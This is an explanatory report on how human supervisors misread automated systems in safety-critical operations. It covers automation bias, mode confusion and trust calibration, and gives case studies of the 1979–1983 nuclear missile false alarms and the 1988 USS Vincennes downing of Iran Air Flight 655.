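# How Human Supervisors Misread Automated Systems in Military and Safety-Critical Operations

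## Supervisory control and how its outputs are misread

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when something has to change, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. Airline pilots spend most of a flight this way. Officers on the bridge of a modern ship, operators in a nuclear control room and the crews of air-defence missile batteries also work this way. They learn about the aircraft, the reactor or the sky mainly from a computer display, and they act mainly by giving the computer instructions. A supervisor who misreads the display can therefore reason well and still make the wrong decision. In air defence, the crew may fire on an airliner or a friendly aircraft, or fail to stop a real attacker.

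Supervisory control grew out of work on machines too far away to steer by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was interested in spacecraft so distant that a radio signal takes minutes or hours to reach them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, recount his proposal to put part of the control on board, where there is no delay, and have ground controllers direct it from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the same division of labour to underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

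Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, a person sets starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that closes a control loop by itself. The computer measures, compares the measurement with a target, acts and measures again without waiting for anyone. The broad sense also includes a computer that only processes data for display, or only turns a short command into detailed actions, and does not correct itself against the results. It therefore covers decision support systems, which sort data and recommend an identification, target or action for a person to accept or reject. Sheridan and Hennessy add that supervisors may not know which kind of computer they are using, because in both cases they see and act only through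 it.

They break the supervisor's job into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from what happened. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing. Unlike this operator, most of the supervisors in the cases that follow could not see the situation directly.

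### One engagement, from radar echo to launch

In a simplified example with invented figures, a missile battery guards an airfield, and its radar picks up an echo 60 kilometres away. Software links this echo to later ones and opens a track, the system's continuing record of one detected object, with a number, position, speed, height and identity label. The track is an inference, though it looks like a fact on the screen, because the software has to match each new echo to an old one. When two aircraft fly close together, it can attach one aircraft's history to the other's echoes.

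The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or an outdated code. The software then combines the reply, or the lack of one, with speed, height and heading, and labels the aircraft "friend", "unknown" or "hostile", for example. It may also rank the threats and pair each with a weapon. Hawley and colleagues describe an early example, the US Army's Missile Minder, a 1970s command system that recommended which unit should engage which threat and could generate the commands for the air battle automatically if its operators allowed it.

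Long before a radar echo appears, the crew or its commanders still choose which assets to defend, which air corridors to treat as safe and which mode to run the system in. During the engagement, the supervisor can check the software's label against evidence that the software does not use, such as a flight schedule, a call to the neighbouring unit or a voice warning to the aircraft. She can approve or stop the launch and, if the weapon allows, abort or redirect the missile in flight.

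An aircraft 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second, arrives in four minutes. If the battery has to fire before the aircraft is within 30 kilometres, the supervisor has at most two minutes to divide among all the tracks on the screen. Hawley and colleagues write that in the era of anti-aircraft guns, crews detected targets by eye and ear and fired on whatever threatened them. Later crews can fire on targets much further away, and at that range they depend on the machine for nearly everything they know about the target.

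### Consent, veto and the difficulty of watching

Automation comes in degrees. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, reproduce a ten-step scale from Sheridan and Verplank. At the bottom the computer gives no help, and at the top it acts alone and ignores the operator. For weapons the important boundary runs between steps five and six. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, which is consent control. At step six it carries out the suggestion unless a person stops it within a limited time, which is veto control. (Cummings and colleagues use the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception".)

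A supervisor who does nothing because they are confused, distracted or still checking prevents the shot under consent control, at the risk of letting a real attacker through, but allows it under veto control. Cummings and colleagues put the veto window at about 15 seconds for crews of Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, in its automatic mode. They judge this too little time to sort out false targets or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

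There is still a serious case for veto control, because a crew that has to approve each shot may do so too late. Hawley and colleagues argue that incoming missiles have become so fast that engagements require automation, and they credit fully automatic operation under human monitoring with successes against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars.

Consent control can also protect less than it appears to. Cummings and colleagues describe a proposal by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and to set the degree of automation separately for each. In the missile battery, the supervisor consents to the launch, but the launch depends on a "hostile" label that the system assigned at the analysis stage without anyone's approval. A supervisor who approves every launch without examining any of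 the labels delays the process and contributes very little judgment.

Supervisors find it hard to examine a system's outputs for hours. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the growth of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do. According to the studies that Hawley and colleagues review, after about half an hour even highly motivated people struggle to keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. The half-hour is a rough guide, because laboratory vigilance tasks are simpler than work at a real console. Designers sometimes ask operators to keep a log to help them stay attentive, but an operator can copy down numbers without taking in what they mean.

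Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist whose work on automation Hawley and colleagues draw on, pointed out that a good automatic controller hides a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the indicators steady until the controller can no longer compensate. The supervisor then has to take over late, in the worst conditions, with skills that have faded because the machine normally does the work. Simulators help, but they can reproduce only the faults that designers thought of.

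Better equipment does not remove the difficulty and may make it worse. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. This makes sense given the supervisor's experience. If the system is right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who checks every output spends time on 999 checks without finding an error, and one with other work to do learns to stop checking.

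### Four failures

Wrong decisions at a console can involve at least four different problems that need different remedies, but accident reports and news stories often attribute them all to "human error" or "overreliance".

In the first kind of case, a person draws the wrong conclusion from correct data, without being misled by a faulty recommendation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Cummings and colleagues explain that no instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, another part of the cooling system. That level looked acceptable while the core was overheating. Hundreds of alarms went off within a very short time, and the operators held on to wrong hypotheses and disregarded information that did not fit them. Their actions made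 matters worse, and the core partly melted.

Mode confusion is narrower. It is a wrong belief about which mode a system is in, where a mode is a state that determines what a given input or displayed value means. An action based on that belief is a mode error. Suppose a supervisor believes her battery is under consent control when it is under veto control. A track labelled "hostile" appears with a proposed engagement. She doubts the label, so she holds off and phones the neighbouring unit. This would be careful under consent control, because the system would wait for her approval, but under veto control the missile launches while she is dialling. She can make this error even if she read every number on the screen correctly and had good reason to doubt the label.

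Sometimes the output itself is wrong and the supervisor accepts it. Automation bias is the habit of relying on automated output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the supervisor misses an event because the automation did not flag it, as when a crew overlooks a real attacker because the console labels it a friend. In a commission error, the supervisor acts on wrong automated advice, as when a crew fires at a returning friendly jet because the console labels it an incoming missile.

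Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated task less often than its reliability warrants. The standard synthesis of this research is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Their main theoretical claim is that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. If they are right, telling a busy crew to be more sceptical will do little, because the crew's attention is already on other tasks.

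Even a supervisor who checks a display as often as its failure rate justifies will miss some failures through bad luck. After an accident, the term "complacency" should therefore be reserved for supervisors who checked less often than they had reason to.

The remaining failure is rejecting correct output. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Those who distrust it spend extra time checking its low-level functions, and past some point they prefer to do the job themselves. Trust is also slow to return after a failure, according to work by Lee and Moray that Hawley and colleagues cite. A crew that has had nine false alarms since midnight might cancel the tenth alarm without checking the screen, where the speed and heading fit an attack. This is algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice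 that the evidence gave reason to follow. A crew that examines a warning and finds good reasons to doubt it has not shown aversion, even if the warning turns out to be correct.

A supervisor's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Hawley and colleagues, following Lee and See, advise designing for appropriate trust rather than simply more trust, and teaching operators how reliable a system is, what makes it unreliable, and in which circumstances. A single reliability figure is not enough, because the same battery might classify a ballistic missile almost perfectly and do much worse with a damaged friendly aircraft on an unusual course. Performance can also be uneven in newer software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as "jagged" because leading systems manage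 some difficult tasks and fail at others that look easier, such as counting the objects in an image. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a system is safe on a simple task because it does well on a hard one.

Feedback should teach operators over time to trust a system only as much as its reliability warrants, and Sheridan and Hennessy expected this to happen if the system provided enough feedback. Air defence crews get little, because real attacks are rare and a crew may never learn whether an "unknown" that flew away was labelled correctly.

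Any of the four failures can lead to an "error of redirection", this report's own working term for when a supervisor misreads a system's output and therefore sends the system at the wrong object or on the wrong course, or fails to divert it. Misreading includes mistaking what the output means and misjudging how far to believe it. The term covers an operator who steers a missile in flight towards the wrong track, a pilot whose correction puts the aircraft into a descent, and a supervisor who lets the veto window run out for an attack on a friendly aircraft. It excludes mechanical failures, such as a jammed missile fin, and unlawful orders from a commander who understands the display correctly.

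### Why most alarms can be false when the system is good

Calibrated trust also requires arithmetic that people find unintuitive. In an invented example, a battery follows 1,000 tracks, 10 of which are hostile. The software flags 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags about 10 hostile tracks and 20 that are not, so a track labeled hostile has about a one-in-three chance of being hostile.

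Many people would answer something near 95%. The expected counts give a different result:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | All tracks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The software flags about 29 tracks, and only 9.5 of those are hostile. The probability that a flagged track is hostile is 9.5 / 29.3, or about 32%. In the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, it is

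P(hostile | flag) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32.

The 95% is the share of hostile tracks that get flagged. The share of flagged tracks that are hostile is lower because non-hostile tracks outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the non-hostile tracks produces more flags than a high detection rate among the few hostile ones.

Overall accuracy is no guide either. This system labels about 98% of all tracks correctly, but a useless system that never flagged anything would label 99% correctly.

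Improving the detection rate therefore barely changes how often flags are correct. If the software caught every hostile track, the share of correct flags would rise only from 32% to about 34%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 83%. The number of hostile tracks matters as much as the software. With 100 hostile tracks among the 1,000, the original system's flags would be correct 84% of the time, and with only one, less than 5%. So a crew that learned to trust the console in the first days of a heavy attack will trust it far too much once the attacks stop and most tracks are friendly, even though the software has not changed.

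The flag is still useful to the supervisor. It raises the probability that a track is hostile from 1% to 32%, whereas an unflagged track has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being hostile. A 32% probability is a poor reason to fire, so the supervisor should look for more evidence before deciding.

The obvious next piece of evidence is IFF. Suppose that 80% of non-hostile tracks answer the query and no hostile track does, and that the software set its flag without using IFF and makes errors independently of it. If the flagged track is silent, the probability that it is hostile rises to about 71%. But if the software flags only tracks that have already failed to answer, the silence adds no information and the probability stays at 32%, even though the silence may seem like independent evidence. The screen can look identical in both cases, so the supervisor has to know what information the software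 used to set the flag.

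## False missile warnings that supervisors rejected, 1979 to 1983

Three times between 1979 and 1983, a missile warning system falsely showed officers a nuclear attack, and each time the officers correctly judged that the warning was false. In the two American cases, they could compare the display with evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. There is less evidence about the Soviet case, but the officer seems to have relied more on his sense that a real attack would look different.

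### How the American system checked a warning

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed missile warnings for the continent. US senators Hart and Goldwater describe how NORAD worked in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), which they wrote after the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate the alarms of June 1980.

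Satellites first scanned for the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars scanned for the missile itself minutes later. Some natural events resemble a rocket motor in infrared, but they are unlikely to also resemble a missile on radar.

NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays for submarine missile attacks, one fed by NORAD's computers and one fed directly by the sensors.

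Officers had little time to assess a warning. An intercontinental missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and a submarine missile could arrive sooner and destroy many of the sensors and command posts. Officers who saw something suspicious held a "missile display conference" by phone. If the threat still looked possible, they called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders and started measures to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

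### November 1979: a realistic attack with no missiles

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in a memo to President Carter that the NORAD staff could not immediately recognise the attack as spurious and properly began the procedures for a real one (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that the test scenario had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

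The staff had reason to doubt the warning because the sensor data did not support it. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had direct lines from the sensors, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, and NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites showed no launches, the radars showed no submarine missiles, and both were working normally. The officers needed to confirm that the sensors were working because a broken radar would also show no missiles.

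According to Brown's memo, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different decisions.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. Brown wrote that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of nuclear forces. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports instead that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he was writing to the president within two weeks of the event, although he clearly wanted to reassure the president.

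The best-known story about this alarm is second-hand. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him of a phone call at three in the morning. The caller reported about 250 Soviet missiles, called back to report 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the alarm, one minute before Brzezinski intended to wake the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places these calls on 9 November 1979, but Gates or Brzezinski may have confused that alarm with one the following June. Brown's memo mentions no call to Brzezinski, and the June alarm came at about half past two in the morning, when a faulty chip put 2s and 0s, the only digits in 2,200, on the screens.

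Nobody established exactly how the test data got through. Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the remedy, a separate $16 million facility for testing software away from the live system.

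### June 1980: missile counts that kept changing

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. The SAC controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. His display then cleared, and later it showed intercontinental missiles. Later still, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. The military talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, from the National Security Archive, describes sudden large counts, such as 200 and 2,000, and different numbers at different centres.

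Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The staff explained that no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real launch, and the command posts were receiving very different indications when they should have received the same ones.

The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. The chip was in the equipment that put NORAD's finished analysis into messages, so the analysis itself was correct. NORAD's staff had no display of their outgoing messages, so they could not see what SAC was seeing.

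Even after everyone had rejected the warning, the procedures for handling it continued. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident formally and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

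Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC crews started their engines again. This time the officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

NORAD then gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line checks. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, but now required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. Hart and Goldwater defended the earlier engine starts as prudent, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to an attack. The new rule uses up some of those minutes, but it also avoids alerts that the other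 side might see. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers could see an American alert on their screens and react, starting a chain reaction, an unnamed US defence official would not rule it out.

### September 1983: Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that received warnings from satellites. The system reported a small number of missiles coming from the United States, and Petrov decided the report was false. An intercontinental missile would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, and his superiors would have needed much of that time to respond before it landed.

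Petrov later said in interviews that his main reason for the decision was that a country starting a nuclear war would not use so few missiles. He also mentioned that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Radar confirmation would have come late, because ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. If his account is right, he had to base at least his first judgment on the reported size of the attack and his doubts about the system.

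Petrov's reasons are known only from his own testimony, which he gave after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when he already knew that he had been right. People who have made a good decision tend to remember their reasons as clearer than they were. Accounts also differ on what he did. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, while in other versions he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, which left his superiors free to disagree. The American alarms are easier to reconstruct because officials wrote memos within days and Congress investigated.

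Soviet leaders already feared an attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech from March 1981 in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the international situation was worse than at any time since the Second World War. He also announced Operation RYaN, an intelligence programme to look for signs of a coming nuclear strike. By 1983 he was leading the country, and a false alarm reported to the leadership as real would have reached people who were expecting an attack.

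Keating observes that many people who call for a human to make the final decision on nuclear weapons presumably have Petrov in mind. His case is a weak basis for a general rule, because the two American cases show much more clearly what the officers knew and when.

### What makes a check independent

The direct sensor lines worked as a check in June 1980 because they bypassed the faulty chip, which was the only thing wrong, even though they carried data from satellites that NORAD also used. If a satellite had mistaken natural light for a launch, the lines would not have exposed the error, because every command post would have received the same false data. Only a different kind of sensor, such as a radar, could have helped. Supervisors therefore need a check that the particular fault does not affect, but during an alarm they do not yet know what the fault is.

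A blank satellite screen is far better evidence against a mass raid than against a single missile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that working satellites would miss a raid of 200 missiles only once in 1,000 times and a single missile one time in five, and that they show nothing when a warning comes from a computer fault elsewhere. If they show nothing, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of 1,000 for the raid, but only by a factor of five for the single missile. The supervisor still has to combine this with how likely an attack was beforehand.

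*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo by Brzezinski's military assistant, describes a call at four in the morning about a missile warning on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the US West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

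Waiting to see whether a missile lands is a reliable way to check a warning, but the answer comes too late if the missile is real and aimed at a command post. Odom wrote that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He was glad that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but added that the data would have been too uncertain for the president to make a confident decision.

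### Could the same reasoning dismiss a real attack?

Petrov's reasoning that so few missiles meant a false alarm would fail against an enemy who began with a few. Such an attack is conceivable. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts before the main force arrived. Inconsistent data don't rule out an attack either, because a real one could begin while a computer fault was already filling the screens with false data. The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had rejected the June data. They asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data, and left the question open.

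The record of correct rejections cannot show whether officers were assessing the warnings or dismissing them out of habit, because no attack came. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right every time, just as software that never flags anything can label nearly every aircraft correctly. A better test came on 15 March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. One had a range of possible paths that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The officers escalated to a threat assessment conference, so at least on that night, four months after the test data incident, they were not dismissing every warning.

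Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the false alarms might have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. In November 1979, officers rejected the warning in six minutes because the satellites showed no missiles. If the test data had appeared during the March launches, the satellites would have shown some real missiles, and the officers would not have had such clear evidence against the warning.

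Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. The evidence supports them, since the sensors showed nothing and the staff took only reversible steps. GAO (1985) told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments can be true, because the officers were far from launching missiles but did put aircraft on alert, and some into the air, in response to false warnings caused by a test scenario and a bad chip.

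### The alarms that nobody counted

The famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, but only four threat assessment conferences. They found that before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen guessed that the equipment produced false data two or three times a year.

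Staff could resolve an error internally without the public learning of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two errors in two days. On 5 March 1980, a radar computer under test misidentified a simulated target as real, and on 6 March, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out test data as real. Staff recognised both errors immediately. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and was on a shared phone line. The public did not learn of another alarm, on 28 May 1980, for about three decades.

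Without a full count, nobody can calculate how often the equipment failed or how often supervisors caught the failures. The missing cases probably include many quick and correct rejections, so the supervisors may have done better than the famous alarms suggest. Rejecting warnings frequently could also have made them careless. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence", and that officials' complacency in handling them disturbed him.

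## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar tracked the airliner correctly from take-off to impact, but the crew told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. In the American missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the display was wrong and officers used other evidence to reject it.

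The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His analysts compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the position, height, speed and IFF replies of every track and many of the operators' button presses. In comments included in the published report, General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagree about how much the crew's errors mattered.

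### Seven minutes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The ship was in the Persian Gulf because Iran and Iraq, then at war, were both attacking merchant ships there. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at or near the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes chased them, entered Iranian waters and opened fire at 06:43 UTC. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Its normal route took it towards the gun battle.

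The table compares the data on the tapes with what the crew said at the time or later told investigators. All entries come from the Fogarty report, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | Distance | Recorded by Aegis | Said or recalled by the crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft; civil-type IFF reply | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft, 334 knots; same IFF reply | "Possible F-14", with a military IFF reply |
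| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft, 353 knots | Radio warning gives the same figures; an officer says "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Radio warning gives the same figures; one operator later recalls a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Height reports to the captain are still correct |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 ft, 380 knots | Reports of falling height; one operator later recalls 7,800 ft and 445 knots |
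| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft, 385 knots | The ship launches two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

The ship recorded its radio warnings, which show that someone was reading the airliner's rising altitude correctly and saying it aloud until the airliner was 20 miles away. The reports of a descent are harder to check because operators made them on an internal voice circuit that is missing from Fogarty's list of recorded circuits. Accounts of their wording and timing therefore seem to come from memory.

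The captain, William Rogers, learned of a possible threat less than four minutes before he fired. He was mainly watching the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and equipment flew around the combat information centre, the room where the crew directed the fighting. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that an F-14 normally emits. According to Crowe, the first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05.

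### A height without a trend

Four large screens showed Captain Rogers and his senior officers each track's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its height. To find that, an officer had to select, or "hook", the track on his own console and read a small text panel. Fogarty's list of what the panel displayed includes height but not rate of climb, so an operator could tell that an aircraft was climbing only by remembering one reading and comparing it with a later one. Rogers had his own console set to the gunboats and relied on what people told him.

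The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, was the most insistent in reporting a descent. He recalled calling out range and altitude every mile once the airliner was within 11 miles. Crowe lists the coordinator's reports of falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine miles, as the ship launched its missiles. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have swapped range and altitude, or called out only ranges, which his listeners mistook for altitudes.

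The airliner's range and altitude were easy to confuse. At 12 miles it was at 12,370 feet, so its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were both about twelve. As it approached, anyone who mistook the range for the altitude would have inferred a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate that Crist says the coordinator reported. Nobody has established that the coordinator made this mistake, but the matching rate suggests it.

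Several men remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet. It climbed through that height before the missile hit and fell through it 33 seconds after. Fogarty concluded that one air controller was remembering the falling wreck. The ship's message later that day also gave 7,800 feet and descending.

### A military reply from the airport

IFF equipment sends several types of query, each called a mode. Civil and military aircraft both answer Mode III, but only military aircraft answer Mode II. Flight 655 answered only Mode III, with the code 6760, throughout its flight. At about 06:50 the Vincennes's identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

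Fogarty traces this reply to a separate IFF display, which showed replies from one chosen area. When the supervisor selected the airliner at take-off, that area was over Bandar Abbas. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and the supervisor did not move it by hand for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew out of the area, while any military aircraft parked at the airport stayed inside it. That day a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio signals and carrying them unusually far, so a reply from an aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. The supervisor would then have seen a real military code and attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

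The main Aegis computer, which links each IFF reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner, but at least four other operators said they had seen one.

Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply. Crist called a military aircraft on the ground "plausible", and Crowe treated it as a possibility. Fogarty also mentions an Iranian C-130 transport whose code, Mode I-11, looks similar to Mode II-1100. But the C-130 took off at about the time of the missile launch, so it could explain a report made four minutes earlier only if it was already transmitting on the ground.

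A sailor looked for an innocent explanation by checking the airline schedule but found no matching flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the Navy's director of history, blames the failure to find the flight partly on the dark room, a time-zone difference and the airliner's late departure.

### The track number that moved

Warships in the area shared their tracks over a radio data link. The Vincennes first reported the airliner on this link as track 4474. About a minute later USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and sent a message to drop 4474. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. From then on, anyone on the Vincennes who called up 4474 expecting the airliner would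 get the strike aircraft's data. At 06:52 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds.

The Fogarty report establishes all of this from the tapes, but it does not establish that anyone passed the wrong aircraft's data to the captain. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet that now had that number. Fogarty's timeline does not include this exchange. Analysts could not settle the question from the tapes because they could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers had selected on their displays.

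Fogarty concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur", reasoning that no second aircraft had carried the track number 4131. But the mix-up Cox describes requires a second aircraft with the number 4474, and Fogarty's own timeline includes one.

The best evidence for the mix-up is the speed crew members remembered, 445 or 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missile hit, but the jet over the Gulf of Oman was flying at 448 knots when the operator called it up.

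The timing fits less well. The Vincennes's computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator called it up, so it was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest. According to Crowe, the first report of a descent came at about that time. However, one operator remembered a descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles, when the old number was still in use. The mix-up may therefore have first led the crew to believe that the aircraft was diving, but it does not easily explain the repeated reports in the final half-minute.

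Dotterway (1992) gives the idea more weight in her Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. She used graphs, correlation and regression to compare the crew's recollections with the system data, and she interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the data supported his explanation, which involved the track number and a second aircraft. However, Rogers had an obvious interest in that explanation, and the crew gave their recollections after learning what they had shot down. A match between a remembered speed and a jet's speed also cannot show who looked at which console. A later article, *The Vincennes incident*, more cautiously calls the swapped numbers "one possible explanation".

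### The view from USS Sides

The crew of USS Sides tracked the same airliner and heard the Vincennes identify it as an F-14. The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, had his ship's missile radar lock on to the aircraft. A fighter would probably have detected the lock and reacted, but airliners do not normally carry the receiver needed to detect it. The aircraft did not react, emitted no fighter radar signals and kept climbing.

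Sources differ on what Carlson concluded. According to Cox, he judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner but did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. The Fogarty report says only that he considered the aircraft a "non-threat". His reasons included its distance from his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, and the lack of radar signals. He noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and turned to an Iranian patrol aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says he worked out what had happened only as the wreckage was coming down.

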